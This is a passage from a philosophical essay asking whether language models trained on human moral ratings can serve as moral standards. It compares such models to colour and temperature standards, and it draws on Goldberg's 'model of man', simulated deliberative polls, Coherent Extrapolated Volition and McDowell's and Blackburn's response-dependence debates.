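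A different remedy is to require a certain amount of sympathy and to describe it as a psychologist might, for example by how much a person's pulse rises at the sight of someone in distress. This assumes no moral facts and doesn't automatically make the judge's verdict correct, but the equation is then no longer a priori. Yates quotes Wright's proposal to replace trivial conditions with substantial ones and check whether people can still know the equation by reflection. The equation for red passes this check. But someone who fully understands "culpably insensitive" can still wonder whether judges whose pulse rises enough are too hard on Jones.

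The main difficulty with the reply seems to be describing good moral judges without moral assumptions. If the developer describes them in moral terms, it follows from the description that they are right, but the description assumes what it was meant to explain. If the developer uses other terms, it remains an open question whether the judges are right.

Even describing a judge as "rational" can involve a moral assumption. Jaffro imagines a man who hates his neighbor's garden dwarfs and believes that fully rational agents would want him to keep quiet about it. They might want this because the neighbor has a right to decorate his own garden, because he is sensitive about it, or because the two must go on living side by side. The man's view of what these agents would want depends on the moral ideas he already has. If "fully rational" means dutiful, saintly or devoted to maximizing happiness,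 the description already assumes a moral theory.

### A separate standard for each population

Railton (2003), in *Red, Bitter, Good*, considers how far value resembles color, and his answer suggests another way to avoid choosing judges on moral grounds. His formula for red refers to actual normal humans in actual normal circumstances. If everyone became color-blind tomorrow, tomatoes would still be red, because people's present vision would still set the standard. He thinks "good" works more like "bitter". The same food can be bitter for one person and sweet for another, and neither is wrong.

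Yates gives a simplified version of his argument. In the future, people reproduce by cloning and no longer think that being related matters morally. Ed is a clone of Ethan, but they grew up apart and neither knows of the connection. They happen to share a taxi with a third man, Bill, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. If our present responses were the standard for everyone, it would be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, and people of his time would have lost their sensitivity to the value of kinship. Railton expects readers to accept that, from Ed's point of view, talking to Bill is better. The equation then becomes:

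*x is good for population P if and only if, in normal conditions, x is disposed to cause moral approval in normal members of P.*

A researcher can find the normal members of a population by survey, without asking whether they are morally suitable. This would suit a model that makes separate predictions for each society. But Yates points out that, on this theory, cruelty to animals would be good for any population whose normal members approved of it. Some people will accept that implication, though many will reject the theory because of it.

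The equation also doesn't determine whose standard applies when populations mix. Jones may come from a town where people tease one another about their divorces, and his colleague from one where nobody would. If their manager asks a model whether the remark was wrong, the answer depends on which town's population the developer chose for the model to represent, so the developer still has to make a moral decision.

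### A circle that still informs

The philosophers David Wiggins and John McDowell accept the circle and deny that it is a defect. For example, Wiggins, whom Jaffro quotes, says that funniness and amusement are "made for one another", so that neither makes sense without the other.

McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, asks what kind of response amusement is. An inclination to laugh is not enough to identify it, since people also laugh from embarrassment. He suggests, without committing himself, that the only way to pick out the right kind of laughter may be to say that the person finds something comic. Nausea, by contrast, can be recognized without any idea of what makes a thing nauseating. McDowell also suggests that neither values nor people's sentiments need come first, whereas Simon Blackburn had written as if one had to come from the other.

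A circular account can still teach people something if they already partly grasp both ideas. A child who enjoys jokes might learn from hearing that a funny story is one that amuses people with a good sense of humor, whereas someone who had never been amused would not. But Jaffro distinguishes repeating "funny" when stating the response, as in "people find it funny", from including a sense of the funny among the conditions for judging. The first is harmless, but the second would ruin the account, because that sense is what the account was supposed to explain. Wright's requirement of moral suitability is a repetition of the second kind, so it can't be defended in the same way as "finds it funny".

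McDowell also replies that people can rank sensibilities from within, for example by using their understanding of what is really funny to work out what makes one sense of humor more discriminating than another. Blackburn's ranking of moral sensibilities, as McDowell reports it, relies partly on tests such as whether a sensibility is consistent and helps to secure social order and cooperation. A harsh and conformist morality might do well on those tests. It would then take a moral argument to say that order matters more than whatever that morality suppresses, so the tests may be less neutral than they look.

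On McDowell's approach, a developer could exclude Victor for failing to see why humiliation matters, and defend the decision with reasons. This may be the best anyone can do. But two developers with different moral views could not rely on this approach to select equivalent judges, whereas two laboratories that have never communicated can get equivalent observers by following the CIE's instructions. McDowell also gives up part of the comparison that made the color instrument's authority easy to understand. If neither the responses nor the values come first, matching the responses of even a carefully chosen panel doesn't by itself make a judgment correct.

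### Starting from shared judgments

A developer could also start from moral judgments that almost everyone shares, such as the judgment that humiliating a child for fun is wrong. Raters who get these cases right would form the panel and judge harder ones. When their verdict on a hard case conflicts with a principle they hold, they would revise whichever they are less sure of. They could even revise their judgments about the starting cases. Philosophers call the result of this process of adjustment *reflective equilibrium*.

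Victor would probably fail at the first step. The twenty raters might pass, since a person can condemn humiliating a child and still excuse Jones. This is an advantage because choosing the judges doesn't by itself settle the disputed case. The method still fails Wright's independence condition because it assumes that some acts are wrong, though it need not assume anything about Jones's remark.

Its weakness is that the starting judgments may be wrong. In a slaveholding society, nearly everyone could have agreed that slavery was permissible, and the first step would then have removed abolitionists from the panel. The remaining members might have noticed that slavery conflicted with their own belief that cruelty to helpless people is wrong, but they might equally have decided that this principle didn't apply to slaves.

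The CIE's table was easier to correct because researchers had chosen the observers who disagreed with it by testing their eyesight, without checking whether their color matches agreed with the table. Raters who are chosen for accepting certain moral judgments are less likely to overturn those judgments later. A developer could reduce this risk by using few starting cases and recording what the rejected raters said.

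Calculating the standard with several different panels would also help. Jones's remark is rated 6.0 with the twenty callous raters and 7.0 without them, so it is above the middle of the scale either way. If fifty of the 100 raters had been callous, the full average would have been 4.5. The developer's choice of panel would then have determined whether the remark was rated above or below the middle, and the developer would have had to defend that choice with moral arguments.

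## Checking predictions of responses that nobody has given

However carefully a developer chooses a panel to rate Jones's remark, its members can report only what they think now. The right standard may instead be what people would think in better conditions or after full reflection, and perhaps nobody has ever given that response. Kilov and colleagues fear that a model which predicts people's verdicts will reproduce their mistakes. A possible reply is that the model could learn what the mistakes are and leave them out:

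1. People's actual moral judgments contain distortions.
2. Researchers can identify these distortions.
3. A model trained on many judgments can estimate their effects and subtract them.
4. What remains is closer to the idealized response than people's own judgments usually are.

Few people would deny the first premise. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) lists ignorance, confusion and bias among the faults of human moral judgment. It proposes a method for building human morality into AI, using the allocation of kidneys for transplant as an example.

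Whether the other premises hold depends on how much the correction is supposed to change. It could remove momentary noise, such as the effect of someone's mood that morning. It could remove known distortions, such as the effects of order, wording, fatigue, self-interest and false beliefs. Or it could change a person's values to those they would hold after reflection.

### Removing noise

In psychology, as in color matching, a formula can be more accurate than the person it imitates. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that weighted 11 of those scores to reproduce the psychologist's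 ratings as closely as possible. The formulas used no information about the diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated.

The improvement was small, from a correlation with the diagnoses of 0.28 for the typical psychologist's ratings to 0.31 for the typical formula's. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

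Goldberg's explanation is noise, since a psychologist may rate identical scores differently on different days and a formula never does. He used two equations to show when this matters:

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

person's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- *Rₑ* is how well the best possible formula of this type predicts the diagnoses.
- *G* is how closely the person's formula agrees with that best formula.
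- *Rₛ* is how closely the person's ratings follow their own formula.
- *C* measures any skill the formula misses, such as noticing a telling combination of scores.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula's accuracy is then 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Departing from the formula reduces the first part of the psychologist's accuracy to 0.24, and the extra skill adds back only 0.05. (The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the measured 0.28 because these are averages.)

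Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than imitating one of them, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove, and it lost some of the group's skill. A language model that predicts the average moral judgment may similarly gain little from further smoothing.

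Goldberg could tell that the formulas were more accurate only because he had the diagnoses. Doctors had also made these, so they could be wrong, but they were separate from the ratings he was testing. He intended the method for places without such a check, such as a suicide prevention center that seldom learns what happened to its callers. He thought it reasonable to assume that a method that worked where he could check it would work in these places too.

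Moral judgments have no equivalent of the diagnoses, but researchers can still check whether a formula removes noise. They could ask Lena, the survey respondent, to rate the same forty lies every month for a year. If a formula fitted to her January ratings comes closer to her yearly averages than the January ratings do, it has removed some noise. But Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that a formula fitted to judges' judgments will reproduce any misconception the judges share about a piece of information.

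Another of his results shows why it is hard to identify a better judge than the average. Formulas for psychologists who were close to the group's average did about as well as the average. Formulas for those far from it did either much better or much worse, and without the diagnoses there was no obvious way to tell which. Similarly, in a survey on slavery in 1800, an early abolitionist and a crank might both have given answers far from the average.

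### Removing known distortions

Researchers can measure a distortion by varying its cause at random. Suppose a random half of a group rates Dana's lie after reading about a man who cheats his mother out of her house, and the other half rates Dana's lie first. If the average ratings are 2.5 and 3.5, the order of the cases has changed the rating by a point. A model could learn from many such experiments how much order, wording, tiredness or a personal stake usually changes a rating.

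But the experiment doesn't show which order is better. The fraud may have made Dana's lie seem trivial by contrast, or it may have reminded readers what a serious lie is like. Hume thought good critics needed experience comparing works, and by that standard the people who read about the fraud first were better prepared. Averaging the two groups' ratings would give 3.0, which might be further from the idealized response than one group's rating.

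False beliefs are much easier to deal with than anger, disgust or loyalty to a friend, because researchers can tell people about Omar's savings and ask again. An experiment can show that anger makes people judge Jones more severely, but whether anger distorts their judgment or helps them see what he did is partly a moral question. The circularity objection to describing good judges also applies to describing distortions.

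The fourth premise can fail even if every distortion on the list is real, because removing one distortion can make a prediction worse if it was offsetting another. Suppose the idealized rating of a lie is 6.0. Careless reading lowers people's ratings by 2.0, and dislike of the liar raises them by 1.5, so the average is 5.5. A model that identifies only the dislike and subtracts its effect will predict 4.0, which is further from the ideal than the uncorrected average.

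In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that would mainly make corrections of this type. They model it on Firth's ideal observer, but users supply the moral principles, either by stating them or by answering questions that let the software infer them. The software would then gather the facts and work out what those principles imply. For example, a shopper who cares about animals but has no time to find out how hens are kept would learn which eggs to buy. A panel of experts would set some limits, so that the software never advised anyone to kill or steal.

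Some of this advice is easy to check, for instance by visiting the farm. But Giubilini and Savulescu admit that their proposal does not fully solve what they call the "bootstrapping problem", because users would assess the advice by the same principles that produced it. Suppose a woman says she wants to do as much good as possible, and the software recommends giving away half her income. She refuses, thinks it over and settles on a third. Giubilini and Savulescu see such conflicts as useful steps toward reflective equilibrium. However, the advice may not have reflected her values, or she may have backed away out of self-interest, which the software was supposed to correct for. Asking her beforehand what a stranger with her income should give would help to tell these explanations apart.

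### Evidence from deliberative polls

Researchers can check a prediction of how people would respond under good conditions by creating those conditions. They can recruit people with no stake in the case, let them rest, give them the facts and vary the order of the questions. When a model disagrees with ordinary raters, such a panel could help researchers find out why, much as smelling the separated components did for the contaminated odor samples.

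The closest existing equivalent is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again. The second survey records what people think after they have had a better chance to consider an issue, though most of the questions concern policy and a few days falls far short of full reflection.

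In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tested whether six language models could reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens from records of real participants' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows what share of those who took a side favored resuming construction, for the real panel and two of the models.

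| | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

After the reading stage, both models were close to the real panel, but support had fallen in the simulations and risen among the real people. Checking only the middle column would have missed this difference. After discussion, all six models had a majority against the reactors. A prediction that nobody would change their mind would have been off by about two points.

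The debates also had less influence than they seemed to. When Jang and colleagues repeated the procedure with each simulated citizen seeing only its own earlier remarks, the final shares were within nine points of those from the debates. In every model, an argument changed fewer positions when it was labeled as coming from another participant than when it had no label.

These results count against simulating deliberation through role-play, at least with models that had extended reasoning switched off and were given five facts about each person. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could forecast a panel's opinion if asked directly. This poll can't settle that question, because all six models had already learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction.

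*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, and most of the participants discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. Across 65 proposals, the average changes of opinion after these conversations were positively related to the changes in the polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such relationship. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, and the conversations did not.

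Hewitt and colleagues measured the models' influence on people, which is different from predicting what people will think. But the models may give people some of the same reasons that change their minds in a deliberative poll. If so, researchers could use the change in people's views after a short conversation to forecast the change after several days of deliberation, and test that forecast against new polls.

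### A test that could fail

A fair test would use perhaps fifty moral disputes that nobody had written about before the model's training ended. A random sample of people would rate how wrong each act was. The model would receive their average ratings and the briefing materials, and researchers would record its predictions before any discussion. Some of the sample would then deliberate in two panels that had no contact with each other. The rest would answer again later without deliberating, to show how much opinions change anyway.

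The model's average error would have to be smaller than the error from predicting that nobody will change their mind. It would also have to be smaller than the error of the typical forecast from people who have the same information as the model and are trying to predict the panels' ratings. Asking people for forecasts gives them the same task as the model. Strimling and colleagues did not give people the same task.

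Correlation with the final ratings would be a poor score, as four invented cases show.

| Case | Before deliberation | After deliberation | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 8.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The model's predictions correlate with the final ratings at 0.88, but the model predicted the wrong direction for every change. Its average error is 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for assuming that ratings stay the same. The correlation is high only because people rate some acts as clearly worse than others both before and after deliberation.

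The two panels might also end up far apart on the same dispute. The model would then have no stable response to predict, and the fault would lie with the standard rather than the model. The test should score predictions of both the average response and how much people disagree. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyzed three large deliberative polls, participants changed places relative to one another instead of all moving in the same direction. In one 2023 event, participants disagreed more at the end than at the start on 9% of the questions.

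A model that passed would show that it can predict the effects of a few days of information and discussion, but it might still be wrong about the effects of thirty years of reflection.

### Carrying values forward

The best-known proposal that depends on such long-range predictions is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ..."

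In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he decided this because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wish is not to kill Steve. Opening the boxes would confirm the prediction about the diamond, but confirming the one about Steve would mean waiting for Fred to stop hating people, which may never happen.

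Yudkowsky calls the gap between people's present views and their extrapolated ones *distance*. At a short distance, people would readily agree with the extrapolated view once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the view incomprehensible. Researchers can check a short-distance prediction by explaining the predicted view to people and seeing whether they agree. They should also present an equally skillful case for the opposite view to a similar group. If both groups agree with what they hear, the explanations are probably just persuasive.

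People's reactions are unreliable evidence about a prediction when the predicted world differs more than a little from their own. Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acts. He points out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. He thinks that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A judge from 1800 could therefore have rejected a real improvement, and a modern judge's approval might show only that the prediction resembles modern opinion. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the AI would need such a judge.

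Yudkowsky also expects the project to fail early and harmlessly if the AI cannot predict human moral judgments. That would catch a system that predicts today's judgments poorly. But two systems could predict today's ratings of Dana's lie equally well and disagree about the rating people would give after full reflection, with one predicting 4.5 and the other 8. No present judgment would show which was right. When an extrapolation becomes too uncertain, he wants the AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. This is sensible, but it requires the AI to recognize its own uncertainty.

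Someone could test such predictions against history by training a model only on texts from before 1800 and seeing whether it predicts that people would come to condemn slavery. The experiment would be worthwhile, but war, law and economic change also altered people's opinions. Counting the modern view as the correct answer assumes that reflection would have led to it anyway. The people of 1800 would not have accepted that assumption, and people today have no comparable set of answers for checking their own mistakes.

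Circumstances can also change what people care about in ways that are hard to predict from their earlier values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a randomized grid in a mathematical game will develop. Even if the hunter-gatherer could have developed the scientist's interests, he could also have developed many others.

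### Thermometers before temperature

The lack of reference cases doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the makers of early thermometers had a similar problem. They needed a rule for working out the temperature from the height of a column of mercury, but testing the rule seemed to require already knowing the temperature. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* summarize a book about this history by Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science.

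Thermometer makers started from fixed points, marking 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils. These points took work to establish. For example, water can be heated above its boiling point without boiling, so the chemist Henry Cavendish advised putting the thermometer in the steam. A moral scale could also have fixed points, such as lending a pen for "harmless" and torturing a child for "extremely wrong".

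The thermometers gave different readings between the fixed points. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. Two language models could likewise give the same judgments about the pen and the torture but different judgments about Dana's lie.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperatures by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50 degrees. Mercury thermometers came closest to his calculated values. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and the chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption. Similarly, calculating the wrongness of Dana's lie from a moral theory would convince only people who already accepted the theory.

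Henri Victor Regnault found a test in the 1840s that needed much less theory. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another, a requirement called *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another 360.5. Air thermometers passed, agreeing to within about 0.3 degrees even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities.

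Developers could run a similar test on moral models. They could train several on judgments from different people, with different wordings and orders of cases, apply the same corrections and compare their predictions on new cases. If the predictions varied with details that shouldn't matter, the method would have failed, and developers could tell without knowing the right answers. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the method works, since language models already share many errors. Regnault's thermometers could also agree and be wrong. NYU's notes point out that two types of thermometer might each have passed his test and still have disagreed with each other.

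If that had happened, scientists would have kept looking for the correct type, because they assumed that a thing has only one temperature at a time. Moral philosophers don't all assume that an act has only one correct moral rating. Suppose that models trained on one group's judgments all rate Dana's lie a 3, and models trained on another group's judgments all rate it a 7. A realist will conclude that at least one set of models is wrong. A relativist may think that both sets are right, each for the people whose values it extrapolates.

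Thermometers also gained authority by correcting people in ways they could understand. After someone holds one hand in ice water and the other in hot water, lukewarm water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. The thermometer gives a single reading, and people can easily see why the hands disagree. They then have a reason to trust the thermometer when they can't find the source of their own error.

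Moral judgments could improve through the same kind of mutual correction. A model might predict that Lena would judge Dana more harshly if Dana were a stranger. Lena could imagine a stranger telling the same lie, notice that she judges it more harshly, and decide that friendship had made her too lenient. She could also decide that friends deserve some leniency, which would give the developers a reason to change the model. Either result would improve the starting point for the next prediction. But thermometer makers could also compare their instruments with melting ice and expanding gases, which stayed the same whatever anyone believed. Lena's judgments and the model's could be checked only against each other and against other people's. After a hundred exchanges, it might be hard to tell whether her judgment had improved or had only become more like the model's.

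## Merited responses, changed responses and reasons

After enough exchanges with a model, Lena might respond to every lie exactly as it predicts. The model would then measure her responses as well as a colorimeter measures the standard observer's. Someone could still ask whether Dana's lie deserved Lena's response. Nobody asks this kind of question about color, such as whether a tomato deserves to look red.

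### Causing a response and deserving one

John McDowell pointed out this difference in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), which otherwise defends the comparison with color. A red thing only has to cause a certain response in people, whereas a virtue must be "such as to merit it" (quoted in Patkowski 2014, *Does McDowell’s Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?*).

A thing merits a response if there are good reasons to feel it, which doesn't mean that anyone has a duty to. (A joke can merit amusement at a funeral where nobody ought to laugh.) The biconditional for wrongness then becomes:

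*x is wrong if and only if x merits disapproval.*

A survey of what people disapprove of can't settle what merits disapproval, because "merits" is itself an evaluative word. Koons (2003) calls accounts based on merited responses non-reductive.

McDowell returned to the point two decades later, in an exchange about J. L. Mackie. Mackie had argued that objective values would be bizarre, because anyone who recognized one would have to be motivated by it. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, found two ways to read McDowell's answer. On the first reading, values are real but McDowell does not answer Mackie's argument. On the second, he answers it but puts the reality of values in doubt.

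In *Response to Dan López de Sa*, McDowell (2006) replies that Mackie was attacking the idea of something that *should* be pursued. Such a value needs to motivate only those who can recognize it. A person who is blind to kindness may watch a kind act and feel nothing, but the act is still kind. The responses that matter are "not merely elicited but merited", and people come to have them by recognizing reasons.

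Suppose everyone in a city knows how duels start and how many men die in them, and everyone admires the men who fight. A model trained on the citizens' judgments correctly predicts that they will admire each of the next 500 duelists. This record is no evidence that the duelists merit admiration, because the citizens would have given the same 500 answers even if the duelists didn't merit it.

The best reply is that merit is within human reach. On McDowell's own account, merited responses are the ones people have when they recognize the reasons for them, so a model could try to predict what the citizens would think after hearing the best arguments for and against dueling. Patkowski goes further and argues that merit, as McDowell understands it, ultimately rests on dispositions that people actually share, some as a species and some as members of a community. If so, a full enough record of those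 dispositions would contain most of what there is to know about merit. Patkowski thinks this view makes moral truth relative to local practices.

McDowell rejects relativism. He allows that two people may disagree about a moral question without either being to blame, but gives two explanations on which the question still has a true answer. The answer may be one that neither person can discover, or one person may be right and the other, through no fault of her own, unable to see the force of a sound argument. In both cases a model could predict exactly what people end up saying and still fail to identify the true answer.

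Like a language model, a citizen who doubts dueling has no private way of knowing whether it merits admiration. She can only collect reasons and see which survive criticism, and a language model can do some of that too. But a model built to predict approval has to treat her doubt as an error, because she disagrees with everyone else. If a model argued against dueling, people would need to judge its arguments, and the fact that it had correctly predicted admiration 500 times would give them no reason to accept its conclusion.

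### If everyone's responses changed

In a 1985 essay, Simon Blackburn imagined people changing so that everything that had looked blue came to look red. He thought the world would then contain no blue things. But if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, he argued, that would not make it permissible, and "it just means that everybody has deteriorated" (quoted in *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*). In *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, Thompson (2006) says the same of slavery, which would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it.

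*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* compares several claims of this form. It sounds right to say that brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different, or that lions would not be frightening if we were not disposed to fear them. Hardly anyone accepts that torturing people for pleasure might not be wrong if our moral sentiments were different. Children seem to make a similar distinction. When told that a teacher allows a boy to wear a dress to school, they are likely to say that it is all right, even if they had first called it wrong. They are likely to say that hitting another child is still wrong, whatever the teacher permits. (This is only indirect evidence, since a teacher's permission is not a change in anybody's feelings.)

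A defender of response-dependence can reply by tying wrongness to the responses people have now, as Railton's formula does for red. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* calls such accounts *rigid*. On one common non-rigid account, whether an act is wrong depends on how members of the agent's own society would respond at the time of the act. If a change in the atmosphere made them all approve of torture, torture would become permissible there. On a rigid account, torture would still be wrong, and the people who approved of it would be depraved.

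The same device works for color, so Blackburn's example may not separate color from morality. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, for example, holds that blue things would stay blue even if a change in human physiology made them look red. The difference may be that most people could accept either answer about color, but few would accept that a change in people's feelings could make torture permissible.

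#### What the tie to present responses implies

According to *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, a rigid account is a form of objectivism. Responses pick out a property without being part of it, as in Pettit's theory of color. For example, people's present disapproval may pick out some feature of acts, such as causing needless pain. Wrongness is then that feature, and an act can have it regardless of what anyone feels.

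*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* develops this idea with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A shape is oval if it would look egg-shaped to people with eyes that work as ours actually do, so eggs would still be oval even if they came to look square to everybody. Someone who knew enough mathematics could state the exact geometrical condition for being oval and use it to sort shapes without being able to see. But the condition would be complicated and of no mathematical interest, and people would single it out only because human eyes do.

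Moral properties may work like this. Someone who lacked human moral feelings but knew which features of acts people respond to could work out that kicking dogs is wrong. Her knowledge would depend on other people's feelings, since she would have no reason of her own to group kicking dogs with torturing people. A language model is in much the same position. If the account is correct, a model doesn't have to abhor torture to classify it correctly, just as a spectrophotometer doesn't have to see red. But the model does have to find the right feature, and nobody has stated the condition for "wrong" as precisely as a mathematician could state the condition for "oval".

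#### Freezing present errors

Suppose a slaveholder in 1800 had tied wrongness to the responses of his own society. If his neighbors approved of slavery under whatever conditions he specified, he could have said truly, by his own rule, that slavery was permissible at all times and places, and he would have had to regard later generations as depraved for condemning it. The rule prevents a moral standard from improving as well as from getting worse. Training a model on judgments up to 2026 and never updating it would fix the standard to present responses in the same way.

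One remedy is to count only the responses people would give under better conditions. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* suggests a provisional list of such conditions. Like Firth's ideal observer, the judge should be fully informed and impartial. She should also have normal cognitive capacities and no psychiatric disorder, and further reflection should not change her verdict. By this standard, whole periods of history could have been wrong, but a model would have to predict responses that perhaps nobody has given.

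McDowell agrees that the standard should refer to us "as we are", but he takes this to include our capacity to recognize reasons. He insists that people's understanding of values is "a work in progress", so the account must not imply that they already have everything right. People in 1800 presumably had this capacity too, since some of them used it to argue against slavery. A standard that includes the capacity avoids preserving their errors, but it gives a developer less to copy, because one year's verdicts don't show how people would revise them. Records of arguments that changed people's minds would probably be more useful, if the developer could tell good arguments from merely effective ones.

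People reject the claim that torture might not be wrong if our sentiments *had been* different. But *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* points out that they accept that torture might not be wrong if our sentiments about it are *in fact* out of line with moral truth. The first claim is about people who feel differently from us, while the second is about our having been mistaken all along. Tying wrongness to our present responses explains why the first claim is false, but it can't show that we aren't mistaken.

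A developer would face this problem whenever opinion moved. Suppose people now rate eating a pig at 2.0 on the wrongness scale, and in fifty years they rate it at 8.0. A model meant to predict the current average would then be off by 6 points if it still answered 2.0, and the developer should retrain it. But if the model is meant to judge whether eating pigs is wrong, retraining will improve it if people have learned something and make it worse if they have only become squeamish. The developer can't tell from the new ratings which has happened. The decision would be easier for a color instrument, because if everyone's eyes changed, paint buyers would want a new table regardless of any philosophical dispute about the old colors.

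### Painting over a deed

In the short poem *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram argues against comparing moral values to secondary qualities such as color. There is always some space between a thing and the person who perceives it, and a layer of paint in that space can lastingly change how the thing looks, and so its color, as when someone paints a red door green. If values were secondary qualities, a sufficiently advanced paintbrush could make evil deeds good. Millgram leaves readers to see that this is absurd.

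Either paint or a green lamp can make a red door look green. Under the lamp the door is still red, because the lamp only takes observers out of normal conditions. A publicist who calls a massacre a "clearance" so that readers approve of it does something similar to shining the lamp. The massacre is as bad as before, and a response-dependent theory can explain why, since the readers are misinformed.

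Changing the facts that a moral verdict depends on is like actually repainting a door. If a man is about to take his neighbor's bicycle and the neighbor agrees to lend it, what would have been a theft is now a loan. People can change an act's moral character in this way only before it is done, whereas they can repaint a door at any time.

Millgram's brush would have to make all good people approve of the massacre from then on, without changing any fact about it or misinforming anyone. If values are whatever causes such approval, the massacre would then be good. On McDowell's theory it would not, because the brush would change what the massacre causes people to feel but not what it merits. Millgram's argument is therefore a good objection to the simpler, causal theory but not to McDowell's.

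A publicist can mislead a language model more easily than a painter can mislead a color instrument. A spectrophotometer pointed at the repainted door correctly measures it as green. The model has only the publicist's description of the massacre, so it may accurately predict that readers will approve and so give the wrong verdict on what happened. Testers can look for this weakness by giving the model several accounts of the same facts, much as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did when they rewrote disputes from Reddit.

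Repetition can also change responses. *Red, Riotous and Wrong* (McCauley, 2007) discusses another of Millgram's arguments. A joke is no longer funny at the hundredth telling, and nobody thinks the bored listener is mistaken. If evil worked the same way, people would rightly feel little by the hundredth holocaust.

McCauley answers that people train their moral responses and that these responses involve judgments about what is appropriate, so a virtuous person's horror would not fade. This is a little too easy, because a person whose horror did fade would no longer count as virtuous. He also argues that moral situations don't repeat as jokes do, but people can grow numb to famines even though no two are exactly alike. A more convincing point is that the hundredth holocaust merits as much horror as the first because it has its own victims, who suffer just as much.

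Anyone who collects moral judgments faces this worry in practice. A rater who has already read three hundred descriptions of violence that day may rate the next one more mildly than she would have at the start. If a developer trains a model on her ratings in order, the model will learn some of her numbness. Shuffling the cases for each rater would spread the effect evenly across the cases but would not remove it. As with the order of cases, deciding which ratings are better is partly a moral judgment.

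### When "it just looks that way" is not enough

If a customer with normal eyes says in good daylight that a sofa looks red, nobody asks for her reasons, and she may have none. Her answer usually settles the matter, except in borderline cases such as pure green, where normal observers differ. But if she says Dana's lie was wrong, a friend can ask why, and "it just strikes me as wrong" is a poor answer.

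Zangwill, in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, calls this requirement the *Because Constraint*. If an act is bad, some non-moral feature makes it bad, and anyone who judges it bad should think that some such feature does. If Caligula acted badly, perhaps it was because he enjoyed causing pain for its own sake. A person can meet the constraint without a moral theory. They may think an act is wrong because it involves cutting up one person to save five, and have no further explanation.

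Blackburn's objection about *supervenience* concerns the same dependence. One set of properties supervenes on another if things can't differ in the first without differing in the second. Colors may supervene on physical properties just as moral qualities supervene on the other facts of a case. But as Kodama explains in *サイモン・ブラックバーン「錯誤と価値の現象」*, a Japanese summary of Blackburn's essay, a competent speaker has to understand only the moral dependence. Scientists discovered that a rose's color depends on its physical properties, and a child who has never thought about it can still call the rose red. But someone who calls one person good and another bad, and sees no need for any other difference between them, hasn't understood what goodness is.

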